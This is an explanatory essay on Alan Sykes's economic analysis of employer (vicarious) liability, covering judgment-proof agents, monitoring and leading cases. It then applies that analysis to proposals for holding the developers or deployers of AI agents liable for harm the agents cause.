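# Sykes's economics of vicarious liability and its application to AI agents

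## Why does it matter whether the employer or the employee is liable?

Vicarious liability makes one person legally responsible for a wrong that another committed. The most familiar example is an employer's liability for its employees. If a delivery driver runs into a cyclist, the cyclist may sue the delivery company as well as the driver, even if the company did nothing wrong. In *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984), the lawyer and economist Alan Sykes examined when this rule is more economically efficient than holding only the employee liable. He wrote about human employees and contractors, but legal scholars now propose similar liability for companies that build or use AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and act on someone's behalf.

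### The legal terms and Sykes's use of them

A tort is an act or omission that causes legally recognised harm to a person or property. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists at least three purposes of tort law: to compensate the injured, deter harmful conduct and punish it. Under the doctrine of respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer", an employer is liable for torts that employees commit in the course of their work. For example, if an employee negligently causes a collision while driving a company car on company business, the employer is liable too. The employer is ordinarily not liable for torts outside the scope of employment.

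Vicarious liability does not depend on the employer's own conduct. According to Open Casebook's *Restatement (Second) of Agency on Respondeat Superior*, the victim has to prove that the wrongdoer was negligent, that the wrongdoer was an employee, and that the negligence fell within the scope of the job. A store clerk, whose hours, pay and way of working the owner decides, is typically an employee. An electrician who comes in to fix the store's lights, using their own tools and setting their own price, is typically an independent contractor, and the store owner is generally not liable for the electrician's negligence. The rule extends beyond the common law. *Vicarious Liability* (Wicke, 2012) notes that nearly all modern European legal systems hold employers more or less strictly liable for what their employees do at work.

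Sykes uses "principal" and "agent" as economists do. A principal is anyone who engages another to act for them, and an agent is whoever takes on the work. The terms cover employers and employees, franchisors and franchisees, and firms and their independent contractors, so he can ask whether the law draws the line between employees and contractors in the right place without assuming the answer. Under vicarious liability, as Sykes models it, the principal and agent are both liable for the full sum. The victim may collect from either or both, but never more than the total. Under the alternative, which he calls personal liability, only the agent is liable. He leaves out cases where the principal is also at fault, for instance by supplying defective equipment or knowingly hiring someone dishonest.

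Sykes compares the two rules using a standard test from welfare economics. Rule A is efficient relative to rule B if the people who prefer A could compensate the people who prefer B and still be better off. Suppose a change of rule saves accident victims $10,000 and costs businesses $6,000. The change passes the test because the victims could pay the businesses $6,000 and still be $4,000 better off. They don't actually have to make the payment. Sykes accepts that the test doesn't address who deserves what, and defends it for liability rules only if society has other means, such as taxation, of reaching an acceptable distribution of wealth. Readers who think tort law exists mainly to make wrongdoers repair the wrongs they have done will find the test incomplete.

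### When the choice of rule changes nothing

An economic defense of vicarious liability has to explain why it should matter whether the law places a loss on the principal or the agent, if the two can move it between themselves by agreement. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, calls this the Coasian question, after the economist Ronald Coase.

Suppose an employee with ample savings faces a 1% chance of a $100,000 judgment over the year, an expected cost of $1,000. Under personal liability, the victim collects from the employee. If the employer is better able to bear the risk, it can agree to reimburse any judgment in return for lowering the employee's pay by $1,000 or a little more. Under vicarious liability, the victim can collect from the employer directly. If the two want the employer to bear the loss, they settle on the same lower pay. If they would rather the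 employee bear it, the employee promises to reimburse the employer and earns more in return.

The victim receives $100,000 in every version. The employer and employee can agree to the same divisions of the loss under either rule, so a change of rule gives them no reason to choose a different one. The employee's incentive to take care and the cost of doing business therefore stay the same.

Sykes stated this equivalence result in a student note in 1981, and Lewis Kornhauser set it out in 1982. Sykes's 1984 article separates two claims within it. The first is that the parties can construct the same arrangement under either rule. This is a matter of logic, and it holds if and only if the agent could pay any conceivable judgment, whether from savings, insurance or a promise by the principal. The second is that they will do so, which is a claim about behaviour. It could fail because more than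 one bargain may suit both sides, and a different starting point could lead them to a different bargain. Sykes finds the second claim reasonable when transaction costs are low, and says that at the least nobody could predict in which direction the rule would change their bargain.

The result requires weaker assumptions than Coase's theorem, which assumes that injurers and victims can bargain at no cost. A cyclist, for example, cannot negotiate with every delivery company in town. For this result, only the principal and the agent need to agree, and they already negotiate over pay, which makes the result hard to dismiss as unrealistic. It fails when contracting is costly or the agent cannot pay. *The Boundaries of Vicarious Liability* (Sykes 1988) describes both conditions as common in practice.

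### Who should carry the risk, and what it costs to move it

Contracting costs would do little harm if the law put the loss on the right party to begin with, so it matters which party that usually is.

Most people dislike risk. Sykes compares a contract that is equally likely to pay $30,000 or $10,000 with one that is equally likely to pay $25,000 or $15,000. Both are worth $20,000 on average, but a risk-averse person prefers the second and will demand extra pay to accept the first. Leaving aside the agent's incentives, a good agreement therefore puts most of the risk on whichever party minds it least, and Sykes expects that to be the principal. Principals tend to be wealthier, and a loss of a given size matters less to a wealthy person. A principal with many agents doing similar work can also expect a fairly steady number of accidents each year, while a single agent may have no accidents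 or a ruinous one. If the principal is a company, the loss is spread over many shareholders, and those who own a range of stocks lose little from a judgment against one employee. Insurance is also cheaper for the principal, who brings the insurer a ready-made pool of risks and needs one policy instead of hundreds.

Sykes draws these tendencies from finance theory and, by his own account, from intuition, and he does not measure them. They can also reverse. A railway passenger is a principal in his sense and the railway is the agent, but nobody would want the passenger to insure the railway. Kraakman, following the legal economist Steven Shavell, adds that there is no general presumption about which side has the deeper pocket outside the ordinary case of large enterprises and their employees.

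When the principal is the better risk bearer, personal liability initially puts the loss on the wrong party, and shifting it by agreement is costly. Sykes distinguishes the costs of negotiating such an agreement, including the cost of learning enough to negotiate sensibly, from the costs of enforcing it. Negotiation is least worthwhile when the wrong is unlikely or small compared with the value of the whole relationship. Few people starting a job would consult a lawyer about a remote chance of injuring a stranger. If the parties skip the agreement, the agent carries more risk than they would both like and asks for higher pay, and if they make one, they bear its cost. Either way, production becomes more expensive, prices rise and the scale of activity falls below the efficient level.

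Enforcement is also a problem in the reverse case, when the law puts the loss on the principal and the parties would prefer the agent to bear it. At common law, an employer who has paid for an employee's tort may recover the whole sum from the employee, unless their contract says otherwise. In practice, employers very rarely try. Sykes's evidence for this comes from two articles by the torts scholar Fleming James, from 1948 and 1954, so it was already thirty years old when he used it. He attributes the rarity to the cost of suing employees and finding their assets, which often exceeds the amount recovered. Because employers hardly ever use this right, the loss usually stays with them, whereas the equivalence result requires that the parties be able to shift it in either direction.

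However, contracting costs have a limited effect as long as agents can pay for the harm they cause. Sykes points out that employees who expect to pay for their own accidents will ask for wages that cover the expected bill, even if nobody discusses liability when they are hired. The higher wages make the business bear the full expected cost of the harm it causes. The remaining problems are that risk is poorly shared and that money is spent on arranging how to share it. Matters are worse when agents can't afford to pay for the harm.

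### Agents who cannot pay

A person is judgment-proof if they cannot pay in full the damages a court would award. The standard analysis is Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Liability beyond a person's assets does not deter them any further. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that brings $100,000 in liability like one that brings $30,000, because they can lose at most $30,000 in either case.

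Gilles (2006), in *The Judgment-Proof Society*, stresses that being judgment-proof is a matter of degree. A person with $20,000 can pay damages of $10,000 in full, but is 80% judgment-proof against a $100,000 claim and 98% against a $1 million claim. He argues that without liability insurance most Americans are highly judgment-proof against most claims large enough to be worth bringing, which he puts at roughly $5,000 and up. He blames the law more than poverty, because exemptions for income, homes, trusts and retirement funds, together with discharge in bankruptcy, keep most of what people own away from those they injure. Firms can be judgment-proof too. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

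Insurance would solve the problem if people bought enough of it, but people who are judgment-proof have less reason to buy it. Shavell calculates that if the person with $30,000 bought full cover for a $100,000 loss, seven-tenths of the premium would go towards losses they would never have had to bear. Many people still buy insurance, and Gilles observes that homeowners ordinarily carry significant cover. The shortfall in cover is largest among people with few assets.

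Suppose a building firm hires a contractor for a job that could injure passers-by. The contractor has $50,000, and an accident would cause $1,000,000 of harm. Precautions costing $5,000 would cut the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. Only the contractor is liable, whether or not he was careful.

| Per job | Without care | With care |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | $0 | $5,000 |
| Expected harm | $20,000 | $10,000 |
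| Contractor's expected payment to victims | $1,000 | $500 |
| Expected harm that goes unpaid | $19,000 | $9,500 |
| Total expected cost to the contractor | $1,000 | $5,500 |
| Total expected cost to society | $20,000 | $15,000 |

Taking care costs the contractor $5,000 and reduces expected harm by $10,000, so he ought to do it. But it saves him only $500, so he doesn't. He would need assets of $500,000 before the precautions paid for themselves. A negligence rule strengthens the incentive, as Shavell shows in general terms, because a careful contractor owes nothing. Care would then save the contractor his whole expected payment of $1,000, and the assets he would need fall to $250,000. With only $50,000, he still wouldn't take care. Sykes notes that a very risk-averse agent may fear bankruptcy so much that he takes more care than is worthwhile, but too little care is more likely when the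 possible harm is many times the agent's wealth.

The firm has no reason to correct this, because under personal liability it gains from the contractor's inability to pay the full judgment. Sykes calculates the joint gain to principal and agent by multiplying the part of the judgment that the agent cannot pay by the probability of the judgment. Here that is 2% of $950,000, or $19,000 a job, which the firm and the contractor can divide through the contractor's fee.

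The same gain discourages sensible risk sharing. Sykes imagines a risk-averse employee with $10,000 who faces a 10% chance of a $1 million judgment. The employer can bear this risk better, and would take it on if the employee could pay the judgment in full. But to protect the employee's $10,000, the employer must promise to pay the whole $1 million, and $990,000 of that benefits only the victim. The promise costs the employer $100,000 on average, which is probably more than the employee's wages, and the employee would never give up that much pay to protect $10,000. So the employee keeps the risk. Some principals may even look for agents with little money to do their dangerous work, a possibility Sykes traces to a 1935 law review article.

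Finally, too much of the activity takes place. Suppose the building firm's other costs come to $100,000 a job. The contractor's expected payment of $1,000 is the only part of the harm that anyone in the business bears, so in a competitive market firms enter or expand until the price falls to about $101,000. The true cost, including all of the expected harm, is $120,000. A customer who values the job at $105,000 will order it, and society is $15,000 worse off. This assumes that the victims are strangers to the business. Customers who knew that they might be hurt and never compensated would pay less for the work, but passers-by aren't buying it, so the risk to them doesn't lower the price.

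## When should the employer pay, on Sykes's analysis?

If the law makes the building firm liable for its contractor's accidents, the firm no longer gains from his inability to pay. It faces almost all of the expected harm, so it wants him to take the $5,000 precautions. Whether it can get him to take them depends largely on observability, meaning how cheaply and fully a principal can see whether its agent takes care.

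### Care that the employer can see

Suppose the precaution is a barricade that anyone can see from the road. The firm orders the contractor to put it up, adds $5,000 to his fee to cover the cost, and refuses to pay him if it is missing, so he will put it up. The firm can also promise to cover any judgment against him without making him careless, because his pay depends on whether he put up the barricade, not on whether an accident happens.

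Under vicarious liability, the job costs $115,000 on average: $100,000 for the work, $5,000 for precautions and $10,000 for the harm that still occurs. The firm and the contractor bear all of this between them, so the price rises to $115,000. Under personal liability, the price was about $101,000 and the true cost was $120,000. Vicarious liability therefore makes each job safer, and customers stop ordering jobs that are worth less than they cost. Sykes finds the rule clearly efficient in this situation. He reaches the same conclusion for agents who can pay but find it costly to contract over risk, because the rule moves the risk to the principal without reducing care.

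Courts already hold some firms liable for their contractors in such cases, under an exception for inherently dangerous work. If a contractor digs a hole beside a highway and fails to fence it, the firm that hired him is liable, but the firm is not liable if a workman building the fence drops a hammer on a pedestrian. Sykes thinks this distinction makes economic sense. A firm can check for a fence in one visit, but it can't supervise every use of a hammer, and few firms would choose a contractor who couldn't pay damages just to avoid liability for dropped hammers.

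### Care that the employer cannot see

Now suppose the precautions mean working slowly and attentively when nobody is watching, so the firm learns only whether an accident happened. Ordering the contractor to be careful achieves little, because a careless contractor will usually have no accident, and if he does have one he can say he was careful. The firm can therefore only base his pay on whether an accident happens.

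The precautions cost the contractor $5,000 and save him $500 in expected payments to victims, so the firm has to provide the other $4,500 of incentive. The amount the firm must put at stake depends on how likely he is to lose it if he skips the precautions.

| What the firm can see | Added chance of losing the money if he skips the precautions | Smallest sum that makes care worth his while |
|---|---|---|
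| His care on every job | 100% | $4,500 |
| His care on one job in five | 20% | $22,500 |
| Only whether an accident happens | 1% | $450,000 |

In the last case, the firm would have to offer a bonus of at least $450,000 for a job without an accident. It won't do this, because it would pay the bonus on 99 jobs out of 100 and reduce expected harm by only $10,000 a job. A penalty would not work either, because the contractor already loses everything he has in an accident. The firm could count his ordinary fee towards the bonus by withholding it after an accident, but the fee on a $100,000 job would be far less than $450,000.

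Vicarious liability therefore corrects the scale of the activity but not the level of care. The contractor still skips the precautions, so expected harm stays at $20,000. But the price rises to the true cost of $120,000, and the customer who valued the job at $105,000 no longer orders it, which saves society $15,000. Mainly for this reason, Sykes expects vicarious liability to be better than personal liability in most such cases, as long as the agent is judgment-proof and transaction costs are low.

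Sykes also describes two ways care might improve. First, a court that hears a $10,000 claim can take only $10,000 from the contractor, but the firm's contract could make him forfeit more, which gives him a stronger reason to avoid small accidents. Second, the firm could look for contractors with more to lose, although for some kinds of work the possible harm far exceeds any available contractor's wealth.

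### Spot checks, dismissal and inattention

Most work falls between these extremes, because a principal can inspect some but not all of it. In the example, checking one job in five reduces the necessary sum to $22,500, which the firm might be able to withhold from a fee. Sykes gives no such figures, but he makes the same general point that a principal who sees some of the agent's work can reward care directly and depends less on luck. Such a scheme still costs more to design than a simple order, because the principal has to estimate how often it will catch carelessness and how agents will react.

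The length of the relationship also matters. A contractor hired for one job has only that job to lose, while an employee, or an electrician whom a builder hires repeatedly, can lose years of future pay. The threat of dismissal works only if the agent earns more in this position than they could elsewhere. Sykes expects that many do, because of union bargaining, rare skills, training that is useless to other employers, or the time and money it takes to find another job. Dismissal then takes away future income that courts can't reach, because a discharge in bankruptcy protects a person's later earnings from the judgment. It also takes little extra effort, since employers have to decide about raises, promotions and dismissals anyway.

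However, dismissal is a weak threat if the employer learns only that an accident occurred. If the contractor's position paid $15,000 a year more than his next-best work, that premium would take thirty years to add up to $450,000. If the employer checked one job in five, a year and a half of the premium would be enough. A long relationship is therefore most useful when the employer can see at least some of the work.

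Financial incentives may not affect some kinds of carelessness. Sykes suspects that many traffic accidents come from lapses of attention by drivers whose own safety is already at stake. If so, making the employer pay will not make them drive much worse, and is efficient even when contracting is costly. But drivers who use their own vehicles might neglect maintenance, which takes time and money, if someone else pays for the accidents. Sykes offers the point about driving as an intuition and cites a study that casts doubt on it. In 1982, the economist Elisabeth Landes found that limits on the right to sue under no-fault insurance laws led to significantly more fatal accidents.

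### Could the rule make agents less careful?

Sykes argued in his 1981 student note that vicarious liability might reduce care when the principal can't observe it. A principal who has to pay for an agent's accidents gets less value from the agent, and so may pay the agent less. An agent who would lose everything in an accident then has less to lose, and so less reason to take care. If the contractor's fee is part of the $50,000 he has at stake, a $5,000 cut leaves him with $45,000, and the expected saving from taking care falls from $500 to $450.

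Kornhauser called this a mistake in 1982. He argued that if the agent would accept lower pay under vicarious liability, the employer could have offered the same low pay under personal liability, and a rational employer would already have done so. Sykes replied in 1984 that this argument holds only if agents have no bargaining power and employers can hire as many as they like at the going wage. Workers with a union or a rare skill earn more than the minimum they would accept, and an employer facing new costs may bargain away some of the excess. Even in a competitive market, pay can fall when employers want fewer workers.

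Kornhauser also described the opposite possibility, that a liable principal might overpay an agent so that the agent has more to lose. Sykes doubted that this happens often and suggested checking whether liable principals do pay extra, but he had no data. In his reply, he shows that pay and care could fall but doesn't claim they fall by much. The expected liability per agent is often small, employers compete for workers, and the gain from a better scale of activity will probably outweigh any loss of care. Kraakman's later survey of the field nevertheless repeats the warning that liability may reduce safety if the principal cannot monitor the agent.

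### When vicarious liability is inefficient

The case against vicarious liability is strongest when the agent can pay, the principal can't observe the agent's care, and contracting is costly. Under personal liability, a solvent agent already has good reason to be careful, and the price of the work includes the expected harm. If the law makes the principal liable too, victims will tend to collect from the principal, who can't cheaply recover the money from the agent. The agent then takes less care, and accidents and prices rise needlessly. Sykes allows that better risk sharing could still outweigh this loss, so even here the answer depends on facts he does not have.

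A taxi passenger is the principal, as on a railway, yet nobody thinks the passenger should pay when the driver hits a pedestrian. Sykes rejects some of the usual explanations, because passengers can ask a driver to slow down and a window sticker could show them which drivers carry enough insurance. He is more persuaded by the costs after an accident, when a liable passenger would need a lawyer and would then have to recover the money from a driver they may never meet again.

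The case for vicarious liability is also weaker if the victims are well-informed customers. Suppose a garage's customers know how careful its mechanics are and whether they could pay for an injury. Customers will pay less for repairs if the mechanics are careless or couldn't pay for an injury, so the garage already bears the cost of the risk and has no incentive to do too many repairs. Making the garage liable would raise its costs, but customers would pay that much more for the added protection. Sykes doubts that customers often know this much, because a small risk is rarely worth investigating. He concludes that little would be lost by applying the same liability rule to customers and strangers.

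### The service station in Battle Creek

Sykes tests his analysis on a Michigan case, whose facts the Seventh Circuit describes in *Smith v. Cities Service Oil Company* (1965). In July 1960, Jon Smith was driving his family towards Battle Creek when his car broke down. The first station he reached had no mechanic, and someone there sent him across the street to a Cities Service station run by Richard Ramon. Ramon was pouring petrol into the carburettor from an open can when the car backfired and set the can alight. He dropped or threw it, and the burning petrol ran down the back of Smith's young son Michael.

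The Smiths sued the oil company. A jury found in their favour, but the trial judge set the verdict aside, ruling that Ramon was not the company's agent, and the appeal court agreed.

Ramon had been a spray painter at a taxi factory until he saw a "For Lease" sign in the station window. Cities Service owned the premises and the pumps. The lease set a minimum rent of $150 a month, but the company charged him $1 a month for the first three months and kept the rent low afterwards. For three months over the winter, it guaranteed him net earnings of $335 a month. He was the station's eleventh operator in less than seven years. He filed for bankruptcy in April 1961, less than nine months after the accident.

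The court asked who actually controlled the business. Ramon chose his opening hours, hired his own attendants, kept his own books and set his own prices for repairs. He bought repair parts from other suppliers, and the court found that Cities Service made no profit from the repairs. Company representatives visited fairly regularly and suggested changes, but the court gave this little weight because most service station leases had similar features.

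Sykes thinks the result was almost certainly inefficient. Cities Service kept a marginal station open to sell its petrol, through an operator who had nothing to lose and whose victims could not claim the land or equipment. Sykes finds it absurd to say that the company gained nothing from the repairs, because repair work brought customers to the pumps and made the lease attractive to someone like Ramon. If the company had been liable, it would have had to make the station safer or close it.

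More generally, Sykes argues that oil companies are well placed to make their operators careful. They already write detailed contracts, they could require proof of insurance, and the representatives who sell and deliver their products could inspect for hazards on the same visits. He also expects operators to value a continuing relationship, which makes termination a useful threat. This doesn't fit well with Battle Creek, where the ten operators before Ramon had lasted about eight months each. The oil company could still have inspected the station and required insurance, and the argument about keeping an unprofitable station open doesn't depend on how long the operators stayed.

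Sykes contrasts this with a rural grocery that also sells petrol, where a customer slips while shopping for food. The owner buys fuel from a distributor much as he buys bread from a bakery. Sykes would not hold the oil company liable for the accident, any more than the bakery. If suppliers were liable, each would have to investigate the shop's finances, negotiate over its safety measures and pay lawyers after each accident. The owner might also take less care.

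### The control test and contractors who cannot pay

The Battle Creek court applied the control test, which separates employees from independent contractors by the principal's right to control how the work is done. The *Restatement (Second) of Agency*, an influential summary of the common law, lists ten factors for courts to consider. Sykes finds that many of them bear on efficiency. If the worker has a separate trade, special skills and their own tools, the principal probably knows less about the risks and how to reduce them. A long job and hourly pay suggest a continuing relationship.

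But courts also count control that has nothing to do with safety. In service station cases, they have considered who sets the opening hours and whether the contract requires clean restrooms. The test also refers to control under the parties' agreement, so a principal can escape liability by agreeing not to control work that it could easily supervise. Sykes would ask what the principal can observe and influence at reasonable cost. His most serious objection is that the ten factors don't include the agent's ability to pay.

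The distinction is still important. Van Loo (2020) notes in *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability* that businesses increasingly rely on outside call centres, delivery services and ride-sharing drivers.

One American court did take the contractor's finances into account, in *Becker v. Interstate Properties* (1977). Quimbee's *Becker v. Interstate Properties*, a summary for law students, recounts that a developer's subsidiary hired a company to help build a shopping centre, and that company hired a subcontractor. The subcontractor's truck driver hit Gary Becker, an employee of the first company, and the subcontractor could not pay. The federal appeal court had to predict how New Jersey's courts would decide the case. It relied on a remark the state's supreme court had made eighteen years earlier, that a hirer might be liable for failing to choose a financially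 responsible contractor. It concluded that the victim could recover from the hirer if the hirer had required less insurance than was usual in the trade.

Sykes approves of limiting this exception to contractors who can't pay, since that is when personal liability works worst. He prefers it to one commentator's proposal to make every principal liable for every agent. But he objects to using trade practice as the standard, because if every firm in a trade saves money by hiring uninsured contractors, that becomes the usual practice. He would excuse the hirer only if contracting over risk is costly and the hirer has no cheap way to keep the contractor careful.

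New Jersey's own courts did not follow the prediction. In 1988, in *Cassano v. Aschoff*, a state appeal court held that hiring a contractor who turned out to be negligent and uninsured was not enough to make landowners liable.

### How the rule affects what employers choose to see

Sykes generally treats observability as a feature of the work. Arlen and MacLeod (2005), in *Beyond Master-Servant*, argue that the liability rule also affects how much control organisations choose. Organisations are liable for employees but not for contractors, so they have a reason to hire contractors who cannot pay damages and to avoid direct control even when it is the efficient way to ensure care.

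The building example shows how strong this incentive can be. Under the usual rule, a job costs the firm $115,000 if it employs a worker and supervises the precautions, but $101,000 if it uses the judgment-proof contractor. The firm saves $14,000 by giving up control, while the true cost of the job rises from $115,000 to $120,000. Sykes's proposed changes to the control test would reduce the problem, so the criticism applies most strongly to current law, under which a firm can often avoid liability by choosing a different form of contract.

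A related problem is that liability can discourage employers from monitoring their employees. Kraakman describes work by Jennifer Arlen from 1994, and by the economists Chu and Qian from 1995, on wrongdoing that is hard for outsiders to detect. The employer's own records may be the best evidence that an employee was negligent, so closer monitoring can prevent accidents but also make the employer more likely to lose in court when one occurs. As a result, some employers may monitor too little or keep what they learn to themselves. Possible remedies include making employers liable for failing to monitor reasonably, and preventing courts from using internal safety audits against the employers that conduct them.

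### Wrongs outside the job

The 1984 article leaves out torts beyond the scope of employment. Sykes addressed these in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1988 with a test he calls enterprise causation. A business fully causes an employee's wrong if the wrong could not have happened had the business closed and the employee stayed unemployed. It partially causes the wrong if closing would have made it less likely but still possible. For example, a garage fully causes its mechanic's faulty repairs, but it doesn't cause his violence at home unless the stress of the job makes that violence more likely.

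Sykes compares the risk a worker poses in a job with the risk he would pose while unemployed, because comparing one job with another could hide the harm that employment adds. He imagines someone who has a 10% chance of causing $10,000 of harm while unemployed, and a 20% chance while working for either of two department stores. Hiring him adds $1,000 of expected harm. If each store compared itself with the other, the added harm would seem to be zero, and both would hire too many people. Ideally, the store would pay for only the added $1,000. If courts must choose between full liability and none, the argument for full liability is stronger when the job contributes more to the risk.

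A business may also be able to prevent a wrong that it did not cause. Sykes would then hold it liable only if it failed to take reasonable steps, because strict liability would make it pay for harm that would have happened even without the business.

This test would change how courts treat employees who run personal errands during working hours. Courts often ask how far the employee strayed from the assigned route, or whether the employer could have foreseen the detour. Sykes would make the employer liable for a traffic accident on such an errand if the employee probably wouldn't have run that kind of errand without the job. The employer would also be liable if the job substantially increased the risk, for example by sending the employee to drive in an unfamiliar city. If the employee would have made the same trip at the weekend, the employer would not be liable. Banning such errands could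 cause more accidents, because employees would have to make separate trips.

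## Who would stand in the employer's place when an AI agent causes harm?

Unlike a careless employee, an AI agent cannot be sued, because it is not a legal person and owns nothing. Under personal liability, its victim would therefore bear the whole loss, so whoever profits from the agent would take too little care and use it too much. This is an extreme version of the building contractor's case, with no assets instead of $50,000.

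Victims can sue the companies behind an AI agent for the companies' own failings. These companies include the deployer, which uses the AI agent for its own purposes, and the developer, which trains the underlying model or builds the AI agent. The same company may do both. The victim normally has to prove that the company was negligent or supplied a defective product. Respondeat superior would spare the victim from proving the company's own fault, but it applies only if an agent committed the wrong, and the common law does not count software as an agent.

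Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the definition of agency in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the 2006 successor to the earlier Restatement that lists the ten control factors. Agency arises when one person agrees that another shall act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. A program is not a person and cannot consent. A comment in the same Restatement calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions, even in a way nobody foresaw, the legal consequences for its user are the same as for any other tool. For example, a driver whose brakes fail is generally liable if they neglected the brakes, but not merely because they own the car.

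California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was at fault. The victim also still needs a legal ground for holding the defendant liable.

### Proposals to treat the AI agent like an employee

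Several legal scholars would extend the rule of employer liability to AI agents. The most direct version is Anat Lior's *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), which argues for strict liability by analogy with respondeat superior. The AI agent takes the employee's place, and the person or company it acts for takes the employer's place and pays for the harm even if not at fault.

Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, reaches a similar rule by a different argument. He first explains why a victim might lose under existing law. Negligence requires a foreseeable and unreasonable risk, but a machine that learns may behave in ways its designers and users could not foresee. Even if someone was careless, the harm may have come from something the machine encountered later. Strict liability for unusually dangerous activities, such as using explosives, does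 not fit either, because some autonomous machines will probably be safer than the people they replace. The law would then treat the accident much like a natural event, and an innocent victim would bear the loss.

Huberman would make deployers liable for wrongful harm that their machines cause in the course of deployment, which corresponds to the scope of employment. He would classify the machines as legal agents without legal personhood. He justifies the rule by corrective justice, the idea that tort law exists to make wrongdoers repair the losses they wrongfully cause. That justification would hold even if the rule prevented no accidents, whereas Sykes would drop vicarious liability wherever it raised the total cost of accidents and their prevention. Huberman has in mind machines with bodies, such as self-driving cars and surgical robots, but the mistakes of an AI agent that makes payments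 can be just as hard to trace to a careless person.

In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis (2022) proposes that a corporation employs an algorithm if the corporation has substantial control over the algorithm and benefits substantially from it. The corporation would then be liable for the algorithm's civil and criminal harms as if a human employee had caused them. Diamantis warns that existing rules presuppose human employees, and that some corporations are already automating work quickly to limit their liability. Arlen and MacLeod found the same incentive in the choice between employees and contractors.

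Two of Sykes's criticisms of the control test apply here too, namely that a company's control may have nothing to do with safety and that ability to pay plays no part in the test. The benefit requirement is easier to defend on his analysis because it makes the company that profits from an activity pay for the harm the activity causes. When a developer runs an AI agent on its own servers and sells access to a deployer, both might have enough control and benefit to qualify, and the test alone would not determine how they should share the loss.

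In *Vicarious Liability for AI*, Diamantis (2023) sets out criteria for any rule that decides who is liable when AI causes harm. These include good outcomes, a realistic prospect of adoption, and support for values such as explainability in programming. He concludes that most available models fail these criteria. Because his aims include efficient incentives for developers and deployers as well as justice for victims, the essay is closer to Sykes's concerns than an argument based on legal similarity alone.

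Kolt makes more use of economics, but mainly to work out how to keep AI agents under control, while Sykes takes a harm and asks which party should pay for it. Kolt draws on the general theory of principals and agents, together with agency law, to identify where AI agents may go wrong. They may know things their users don't, have too much discretion, or fail to serve the user loyally. He argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work poorly for systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Liability is one of three principles he proposes for governing AI agents, along with inclusivity and visibility.

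Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, cite Sykes when explaining that a principal can be liable because of its relationship with an agent, but they assume that the principal has enough control for the rule to apply. They don't use his model of judgment-proof agents, though they discuss a related problem, how to divide risk between users and providers. Users may be unable to detect or fix a defect in an AI agent, which suggests that the provider should pay. However, providers cannot anticipate how every customer will use their product, and may not want to accept a risk they cannot measure. Gabison and Xian recommend that users and providers divide the risk by contract once legislators and courts have clarified who is initially liable.

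Sykes's economics therefore plays little part in these proposals. Lior, Huberman and the earlier Diamantis article mainly adapt the legal form of the employer's rule. They give reasons why the victim should not bear the loss, but less guidance on cases where the deployer cannot pay and the developer can.

### Should the deployer or the developer pay?

Sykes did not apply his analysis to this choice, but the problem resembles the one with the building firm and its contractor. Suppose a small company with $200,000 in assets deploys an AI agent that could cause $1,000,000 of harm to strangers. The developer could spend $6,000 to make the agent safer for this deployment, reducing the chance of harm from 2% to 1%. Whoever is liable must pay whether or not they were careful.

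| | Without the improvement | With the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the improvement | $0 | $6,000 |
| Expected harm | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Deployer's expected payment to victims | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Expected harm the deployer cannot pay for | $16,000 | $8,000 |
| Total cost to the two companies if only the deployer is liable | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Total cost to the two companies if the developer covers the shortfall | $20,000 | $16,000 |

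The improvement is worth making, because it costs $6,000 and prevents $10,000 of expected harm. If only the deployer is liable, the improvement saves the deployer just $2,000, so the deployer won't pay $6,000 extra for a safer AI agent. The developer has no liability of its own to reduce.

If the developer is liable for whatever the deployer cannot pay, the improvement saves the two companies $10,000 together. The developer saves $8,000 of that, so it would make the improvement even if the deployer contributed nothing. The developer is then in a position like that of Cities Service, which had money and supplied an operator who had very little.

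The scale of activity changes too. The developer would have to charge about $14,000 more to cover the improvement and its expected payments to victims. The deployer's cost, including its own expected payment of $2,000, would rise from $4,000 to about $16,000. A deployer that gained only $10,000 from using the AI agent would stop using it. Society would be better off, because that deployer was gaining $10,000 while causing $20,000 of expected harm.

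Unlike in the building-site example, a developer can often make an improvement once and supply it to every customer. If the $6,000 covered ten similar deployers, each would pay only $600 to save $2,000, and might buy the safer version even though it couldn't pay a full judgment. So a deployer's lack of assets matters most when an improvement is expensive for each customer, or when the possible harm far exceeds the customer's wealth.

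The argument for developer liability is weaker if the deployer can pay the full $1,000,000. The improvement then saves the deployer $10,000, so the deployer will pay up to that much more for a safer AI agent, and the developer can make the improvement for $6,000. If the two can contract at little cost, they should agree to the improvement whichever of them is liable.

However, the deployer also has to be able to judge the AI agent's safety. If it can't, a developer that spends $6,000 on the improvement cannot charge extra for it, because a competitor could make the same safety claims and spend nothing. The developer could solve this problem by promising to pay any judgment against the deployer. It would then gain the full $10,000 from the improvement, so it would have good reason to make it. If such promises are too costly to negotiate, making the developer liable by law would have much the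 same effect.

But putting all the liability on the developer could make a solvent deployer careless. Suppose the deployer could prevent some accidents by having an employee approve large payments. If the developer pays for every accident, this precaution doesn't reduce what the deployer pays for accidents unless the developer can see whether the deployer takes it and set its price accordingly. A developer that runs the AI agent on its own servers may be able to check this at little cost. One that lets customers download the model may be unable to see how they use it, and is closer to the supplier who sells petrol to the rural grocery. With a solvent deployer, the better rule depends on which company can take more precautions that the other can't see, and on how much it would cost them to contract over the rest.

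### Evidence from companies that cannot pay

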